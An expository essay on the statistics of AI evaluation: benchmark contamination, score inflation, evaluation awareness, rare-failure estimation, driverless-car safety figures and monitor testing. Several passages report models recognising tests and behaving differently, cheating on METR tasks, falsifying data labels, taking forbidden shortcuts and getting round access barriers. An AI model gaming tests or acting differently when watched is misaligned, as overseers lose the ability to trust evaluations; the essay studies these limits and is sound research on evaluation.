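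A longer test doesn't help if the model has memorised the same share of its answers. With 1,000 items, the usual 95% interval for a score of 72% runs from about 69% to 75%, which excludes the true figure. If the model has memorised the answers to a share c of the items and its true accuracy is a, it scores c + (1 − c)a, so a tester needs to know c to work out a. Otherwise, the tester can't distinguish a model that solves 72% of problems from one that solves none and has memorised 72% of the answers. Memorisation also weakens the evidence from a perfect score. If all 299 passes on a test were genuine, they would rule out failure rates above 1%, but if 30% came from memory, the other 209 rule out only rates above 1.4%.

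SWE-bench Verified is exposed to this because its 500 programming tasks come from public projects, where anyone can read the original fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported leaked items and faulty scoring. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models under test could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so readers cannot use the formula above to correct the scores.

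The scoring faults have a different cause. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4%). Some hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a function name, and others checked for features that were not part of the task. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who solved only the sound tasks would score about 84%, or less if any of the 362 unreviewed tasks are also faulty. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

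Leaks raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, but an overly strict test can also reveal a leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task did not explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning, the model correctly gave the approximate time when the software project had added it. That knowledge is useful for work on the same project but not on a new one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

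OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because it had found fewer leaks there and no model that could recite a complete fix. In July it withdrew the recommendation because the scoring was faulty. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers counted 249, or 34.1% of the public tasks.

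The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In 69 tasks, the fault the engineers most often chose was a test that let incomplete fixes through, which could account for up to 69 of those passes. At least 36 more were on tasks with other faults, such as missing or misleading instructions. A model could pass these by guessing well or by remembering the original fix, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

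Leaked answers sometimes make little difference to a score. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure facts online, so they may come across leaked answers during the test. Anthropic found 11 such cases for Claude Opus 4.6, blocked the pages containing the answers and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Blocking a page is too late once a model has learned from it, but testers can still write new questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues commissioned more than 1,000 school maths problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to about eight percentage points. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. The strongest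 models' scores fell little, so a model that has seen a test's answers may still be able to solve similar problems without them.

### Choosing the winner on the test

A developer can inflate a score by picking the best of many versions of a model, even if none of them has seen the answers. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the developer tests each on the same 100 items. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best-scoring version will score about 69%. On fresh items it will score about 60%.

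With 1,000 items, the inflation shrinks to about 2.9 points. It is also smaller if the versions tend to get the same items right, as related models usually do. If their results on each item have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation on 100 items halves to about 4.6 points. The developer can remove the inflation by choosing the best version on one set of items and reporting its score on another.

Repeated feedback from a test can inflate a score more than picking the best attempt does. If a developer answers 1,000 yes-no questions by tossing coins, and does this 100 times, the best attempt will score about 54%. If the developer instead reverses every answer in the attempts that scored below half, then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined entry will score about 60%. It would still get only about half of any other yes-no questions right.

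Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to limit this in *The reusable holdout*. The developer has the training data but never sees the test items, called the *holdout*. Whenever the developer asks how well a rule does, a program compares the rule's scores on the two sets. If they nearly agree, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and it does this only a fixed number of times. Coin-toss answers score about 50% on both sets, so the developer would not find out which attempts to reverse.

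This requires someone to control access to the test and keep count, so it can't protect a benchmark that anyone can download and run in private.

In practice, reuse has done less harm to some large tests than this arithmetic might suggest. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, which is hard to explain if the higher-scoring models had gained their lead by fitting the old test's quirks. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected photographs.

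The size of the usual ImageNet test helps to explain this. With 50,000 photographs, even the best of 1,000 equally good models with 75% accuracy would score only about 0.6 points above its true accuracy by luck. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the best of 20 equally good models with 80% accuracy could score about five points too high. ImageNet therefore offers little reassurance about small tests. Researchers also trained their ImageNet models on separate photographs, whereas language models may have trained on the test itself.

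Developers can also choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If the votes used to pick the best variant also count towards its published score, that score tends to be too high, because the variant was picked partly for its luck. An operator can avoid this by ranking the chosen variant on new votes alone.

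### When the system recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, whether stated or inferred, that someone is testing it. If the model's behaviour depends on this recognition, a perfect test record doesn't show how it behaves in use, just as a perfect record at speed cameras doesn't show how fast someone drives elsewhere if they slow down only for the cameras.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem. A system's response may depend on the conversation so far, h, and on any cue, z, that is correlated with being in a test. There are three assumptions:

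- The evaluator sees only a finite set of conversations.
- The hypothesis class includes systems whose behaviour can depend on z.
- Two systems in the class behave identically throughout the test and differently outside it.

No behavioural test of that kind can then tell those two systems apart. In the proof, the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each evaluator input and each system response, averaged over the possible cues. Every factor is the same for both systems, so each test record is equally likely to come from either.

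The third assumption almost states the conclusion. The theorem would hold even without cues, since two systems might differ on a single input that nobody tests. Cues matter because they can make the difference large. A tester who draws 299 items from the operating distribution can normally rule out failure rates above 1%, whichever inputs the failures fall on. But if the system can tell a test item from the same question asked by a real user, it could pass the whole test and still fail every time a real user asks.

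Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half the layouts the agent meets in use. One agent needs the guardrails to find its way, while another is careful when it sees them and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Both can pass all 1,000 tests and then fail in use, so this can happen even when a system doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

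He also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change. Let R be whether the system is in a test or in use, and let I(Z;R) be the information that the available cues give about R, measured with natural logarithms. The difference V between the probabilities of any response in the two settings is at most

√(2·I(Z;R))

If the cues reveal nothing about whether the system is being tested, they cannot create a gap between its performance in tests and in use. A yes-no cue that is right 55% of the time can create a gap of up to 10 percentage points, and one that is right 62% of the time, up to 24 points. The same limits apply to failure rates, so if a system passes 299 tests but has a cue that is right 62% of the time, a tester can guarantee only that its failure rate in use is below about 25%. These limits describe the worst case, and a system that ignores the cue has no such gap.

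### How often models recognise tests

Most published rates of test recognition are based on how often a model mentions, in its answer or written reasoning, that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured this while models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. The card also covers an experiment in which OpenAI gave its models old tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding tool.

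Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a later OpenAI study that compared how six models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations. The test checks whether a model stops when it meets a barrier such as an access-denied message.

| Model | Setting | Runs with stated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | Simulated AI company | 17.1% |
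| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simulated AI company | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed Codex tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed Codex tasks | 9.6% |
| Six OpenAI models | Respecting Warnings test | 57.0–83.7% |
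| The same six models | Similar real situations | 4.6–23.5% |

How often a model mentions being tested depends at least as much on the setting as on the model. GPT-6 Astra mentioned a test about five times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in replayed office work. Models also mention tests during real use, when there is no test. Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion prompted by a task does little harm to a test if the same task prompts it in use. The inference from test to use fails when suspicion is more common in the test and also changes what the model does.

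High rates of evaluation awareness can make even a large sample hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would be about 0.10% to 0.27%. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that with so much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI similarly says that evaluations in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it can be treated much like contaminated ones.

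A tester could discard the runs in which a model mentions a test, but models don't always say when they notice one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so, even though its stated awareness had improved on its predecessor's. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 also had significant evaluation awareness that it did not always state.

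Anthropic also looks for signs of evaluation awareness in models' internal numbers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The measure counts only transcripts in which awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Readers would need that estimate to correct the score.

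### Which way the score moves

In OpenAI's comparison, all six models did worse in the test than in similar real situations, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, although the usual fear is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. The results apparently depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched the real situations only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the comparison does show that a score from a recognised test can't be treated as an upper limit on good behaviour.

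A better way to measure the effect is to change only the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. They would also understate the effect if the model already suspected a test without the line.

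The effect can also differ from one subject to another. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues with ten mostly older or smaller models. They gave each model a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy, and told it either that someone might monitor its answers or that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the gap in obedience between the two conditions ranged from about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. After allowing for noise, about a quarter of the variation depended on which model was paired with which value, although differences in how the researchers worded the rules may explain some of this. A tester therefore can't measure the effect on one subject and subtract it from scores on another.

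### What private, fresh and real items leave open

Keeping test items private makes leaks less likely, but a developer who repeatedly requests scores can still use them to tune a model to the test. Running a private test on a company's servers also exposes the questions to that company. Secrecy makes faulty scoring harder to find, too. OpenAI could audit the two SWE-bench collections because its engineers could read the tasks and the tests. A customer who sees only a score from a private benchmark has to trust the benchmark's owner.

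Fresh items rule out memory and tuning as explanations for a good score, as long as they differ enough from the old ones. OpenAI built Respecting Warnings after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have trained on it. Astra tried to get round a barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the awareness rates in the later study show that models can easily recognise a test of this kind, even when every item is new. Fresh items can also be harder or easier than the old ones, as the ImageNet replication found. Once a developer has used them to improve a model, they are no longer fresh for the next version.

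Drawing items from real use makes tests harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues collected real coding sessions from AISI's own staff, turned them into tasks and ran them through AISI's simulation. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance. The Opus 4.5 preview did best and was right 62% of the time. Santos-Grueiro's limit allows a gap of up to 24 points at that accuracy, and a larger one for a model that detects tests better.

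The simulation worked much less well for the behaviour AISI most wanted to study. Models could still recognise scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, partly because companies rarely give models such tasks. That rarity also leaves testers with too few real cases to draw a realistic sample. OpenAI warns that a simulation that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

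In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such tasks, though the models may have recognised some of the remaining tests without saying so. It is weaker evidence of how often Astra misbehaves in real use. When another model compared Astra's replayed sessions with the originals, it correctly identified the replay 57.4% of the time. Even if no detector could do better, Astra's failure rate in real use could differ from its rate in the replay by up to about 15 percentage points, which is far larger than the flag rate of 0.063%.

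Evaluators can avoid the gap by checking a random sample of the answers the system gives its users, because the system produces those answers in response to the cues of real use. The ordinary sampling formula then applies again if the checks are reliable and the system can't tell which answers evaluators will check. But users receive the answers before anyone has certified the system, so this method is acceptable only where an early failure would do little harm.

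## Rare failures and long tasks

Before an aircraft carries passengers, evaluators have to show that a catastrophic failure of its flight controls is very unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries several systems that have to meet the requirement.

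By the zero-failure rule, a tester needs three billion hours (about 340,000 years) without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and developers can rarely afford more than ten.

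Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a tester's beliefs should change during a test of realistic length. For a tester who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the probability of another t hours without failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running another million. A tester who starts with a stronger belief in the system can reach a stronger conclusion. In one example, a tester gives a system a 46% chance of running for a million hours without failure. A thousand hours of perfect operation raises that to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the tester's initial belief.

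### Repairing faults and testing faster

Developers could instead fix each fault as it appears and predict the repaired program's reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with results from six programs. In one program, each repair cut the failure rate by about three quarters. At that pace, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

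Testing first finds the faults that cause frequent errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Repairs can also introduce new faults, so a tester who wants to be sure of the latest repair has to restart a long test.

Tests can sometimes run much faster than the system does in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run one every tenth of a second, the average time to the first failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Faster testing is more promising for language models, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Generating three billion answers, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, is expensive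 but possible.

Someone still has to mark the test answers, and a person checking one a minute, day and night, would need about 5,700 years to mark three billion. A program can mark them faster, but then the certificate depends on that program marking correctly. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier argument and noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the marking could be trusted.

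*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, even though it recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Driverless miles

The arithmetic is less hopeless for cars because they fail more often. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to human drivers in the United States. In 2013, human driving there caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

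| Claim to support, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

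If the cars are 20% better, the test in the last row has a one-in-five chance of failing to show it. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles.

Derek Jones, a software engineer, called such calculations silly, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what anyone could prove before allowing large numbers of cars onto the roads, whereas Jones's fleet would already be there.

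Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven much of the mileage that was missing in 2016. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. That is close to the table's 275 million, which applies only if nobody dies. Federal records described in *Data*, a newspaper article about Waymo's cars in Phoenix, include a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The human death rate includes deaths that were not the driver's fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one.

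With one death in 271 million miles, Waymo can rule out only death rates above about 1.75 per 100 million miles, a figure higher than the human average. Any further deaths would weaken the claim. The company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It recently added 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, it would take more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles.

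Waymo can say much more about injuries. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. Those figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. If the human figure is right, the exact 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 85–99%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. For all crashes with injuries, the reduction is 82%, or 841 crashes.

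The human figure is harder to estimate. Waymo starts from police reports, then adjusts the number of injury crashes by 32% because some go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three quarters. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's rates for all crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

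These claims are also limited to a particular kind of driving. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, the comparison leaves out motorways, includes practically no snow and can't fully allow for differences such as the time of day. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. The low average crash rate on city streets did not indicate this problem. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), objects that overall safety figures can similarly make unusual cases seem less important.

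The calculations also treat all the miles as tests of one unchanging driver, but Waymo has been collecting them since 2019 and its software has changed in that time. Strigini accepts that this assumption is normally wrong, but he defends the calculation as a check on exaggerated claims. If all the miles together provide too little evidence for a claim, counting only some of them would also provide too little.

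### A hundred steps in a row

AI *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, usually fail much more often than aircraft or cars. Their difficulty is instead that small error rates accumulate over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time.

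Testing the steps separately requires about as many steps as testing the full task, though separate steps may be easier to set up and mark. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 per step takes about 30,000 correct steps, and 299 successful runs of the 100-step task contain 29,900. The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices its own mistakes. If the agent makes an error on one step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, only one step in 1,000 causes a lasting failure, and the agent completes the task about 90% of the time.

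A small improvement at each step of a long task can look like a large jump in what the whole system can do. AISI's simulated corporate network has 32 steps, and Mythos Preview improved from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 between checkpoints. If the steps were equally hard and independent, its success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

A user who relies on an agent every day also wants it to succeed every time. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, measures this with *pass^k*, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Its agents deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline and have to follow the company's rules. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

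C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The benchmark then averages this over all its tasks. Unlike pass@k, pass^k falls as k grows.

GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If it had an independent 61% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. The actual drop was much smaller, so its failures must have been concentrated in some tasks, while it did others fairly consistently.

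By the same formula, AISI's 2026 results give the first Mythos Preview checkpoint about a 0.8% chance of succeeding three times in a row, and the later checkpoint about 17%. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only ten attempts. The same model completed all six of the longest tasks in AISI's other cyber suite on every attempt, so its consistency varies greatly from task to task.

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of only 17%. An agent that always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth has a pass^8 of 80%, and a user can learn which tasks not to give it.

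### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, combines the length of tasks with the rate of success. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). People with relevant skills first attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and METR takes the typical time of those who succeed as the task's length. Where nobody has completed a task, it estimates the time. Models then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve of the form

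P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability of success is 50%, so h is the model's *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the model itself may take much more or less.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon of 162 minutes but a longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Which model was ahead therefore depended on how often a user needed it to succeed, although differences this small could easily be due to chance.

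Toby Ord, a philosopher, had suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents might fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time. That is the compounding of independent steps again, with minutes in place of steps. A model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would then have an 80% horizon of

289 × ln(1/0.8)/ln 2 ≈ 93 minutes

METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. The model's success rate fell earlier than a constant failure rate predicts, and then more slowly. At ten times its 50% horizon, the fitted curve gives about a 21% chance of success, where a constant failure rate gives 0.1%. This is probably because length is only a rough measure of difficulty, so tasks of each length include both easy and hard ones, which flattens the curve.

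Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives four minutes. Neither number deserves much trust, because a couple of wrongly scored tasks could account for a 1% failure rate, and the curve's slope depends partly on how the model did on very long tasks. A 50% horizon is a reasonable summary of what a model can sometimes do, but it can't be converted into the length of task that a user can safely leave to it.

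METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks in January 2026, which moved Opus 4.5's 50% horizon to 320 minutes, but only five of those tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Even if these five were a random sample and a model completed them all, the result would rule out only failure rates above 45%. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, and considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

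In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated in some of its attempts and it was unclear how to score them. The horizon is about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures, over 270 hours if they count as successes, and 71 hours under a third treatment.

A small amount of cheating can produce a range this wide. If the model's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, moving the horizon from 11 to 270 hours would raise its success rate on 16-hour tasks from about 45% to 84%, which amounts to two more successes among the five longest tasks. Someone who wants the work done should use the lowest estimate, because a result obtained by cheating is useless to them. But that estimate may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the tasks properly even where it cheated.

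### Estimating failures nobody has seen

A developer who expects a billion queries can't rely on testing to reveal a one-in-a-billion failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict such failures. For each test query, the tester estimates the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, even when that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a sample of answers. If the behaviour is producing a particular text, for example, the tester can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of the text.

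They then look at how the highest p grows as the number of queries increases. The method comes from *extreme-value theory*, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to rarer queries. This amounts to assuming that the highest probability among n queries, p_max, follows

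−ln p_max ≈ C × n^(−γ)

where C and γ are constants estimated from the test.

Suppose the highest probability of the unwanted answer is one in 100 million among 100 queries and one in a million among 1,000. The negative natural logarithm of that probability has then fallen by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 5.8 at a million queries, a probability of about 0.3%. So at least one of those million queries would probably get the unwanted answer about once in 340 tries. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would be unlikely to reveal this.

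The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If each tenfold increase lowered the left side by 20% instead, the forecast would be about 0.09%, and if it lowered it by 30%, about 0.9%. Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast the emergence of behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

Extrapolating from rare queries to the rarest ones assumes that the same trend continues. This is plausible if bad answers become gradually more likely as requests are more cleverly designed to elicit them. It fails if the model has an isolated fault triggered by a secret phrase, because queries without the phrase show no sign of the fault. The Fermat rule's rare errors are also isolated, since its results for numbers approaching 341 give no sign that it will fail there. The test queries must also resemble those in use, and a model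 that can distinguish tests from real use may give different probabilities in tests.

Wu and Hilton used models' internals to study a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small language models, with up to four layers, would produce a particular rare next token (a piece of text) on inputs drawn from an exactly specified distribution. They first measured the correct probabilities with about four billion random inputs and kept cases between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had the equivalent of only 65,536 model runs, in which such an output would usually not appear.

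One approach was *importance sampling*, which uses the model's internal gradients to look for inputs that make the output more likely. The tester draws these inputs more often than they really occur, then gives each a lower weight. An input drawn 1,000 times as often as it really occurs counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is right on average if the search can reach every input that produces the output. In practice, the search can miss an entire kind of dangerous input, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

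In the other approach, Wu and Hilton recorded the model's final internal numbers on ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. They assumed the parts were independent, so they could combine any first part with any second part. This turned 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones, some of which produced the rare output. Importance sampling did better, but both approaches beat counting failures in a random sample.

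Either method needs far more information than a black-box tester has, including an exact description of the inputs, which nobody can write for what the public will type into a chatbot. In 1993, Butler and Finelli raised an objection that applies to every method in this family. Experiments can check a method only where failures are common enough to count, and a method that works for those failures may not work for rarer ones. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates against four billion samples, but a tester with a large model and no such samples would have to trust the estimate without checking it.

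### Evidence from outside the test

Since a feasible test adds so little on its own, a claim of very high reliability has to draw on something else. A developer's record is the most obvious candidate. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of development that has produced n products, all of which met the target. For a tester who knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that the next product will also meet it is

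(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Ten successes give a probability of 11/12 that the new product will meet the target. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new product is as similar to the old ones as they are to one another, and that someone has used the old ones long enough to know they met the target. A new AI model often differs from its predecessor in size, training and tools at once.

Careful engineering also provides evidence. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that good practice aims to remove faults, so it supports a claim that a program may have no faults at all, but does not directly support a claim about a particular failure rate above zero. This evidence is useful for a short program that may well be perfect, but much less useful for a language model, which nobody expects to be free of faults. A mathematical proof can go further, but it applies to formal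 descriptions of the system and its surroundings, either of which may be wrong. Combining a record of good practice with a long failure-free test strengthens a claim, though not dramatically in Littlewood and Strigini's judgement.

The failure probabilities of redundant programs can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three separately written programs that vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each program independently fails once in a million runs, two fail together about three times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in a single hour could be anything up to about 1%.

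Experiments have shown that it is a bad idea to assume software versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than they would by chance. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version has a 70% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. The average failure rate is again 0.07%, but two versions fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. AI models that learned from much the same text could easily share hard cases too.

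A test long enough to prove that joint failures are sufficiently rare would also be long enough to certify the whole system. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a shorter test, such as one lasting a year, will probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

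Monitoring raises the same difficulty. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of 1,000, and a separate monitor stops 99% of those actions, so one run in 100,000 ends in harm. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1%, a tester has to see it catch 299 harmful actions in a row, which takes about 300,000 runs of the agent. Testing the agent and monitor together would take about as many runs. Planting harmful actions for the monitor to catch is much quicker, but assumes that the agent's own harmful actions are no harder to spot.

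Littlewood and Strigini favour separate safety mechanisms. A monitor that only has to detect danger can be much simpler than the system it watches, and so easier to analyse. Keeping the two separate also makes it easier to see how a fault in one could affect the other. The advantage shrinks if the monitor is another large model.

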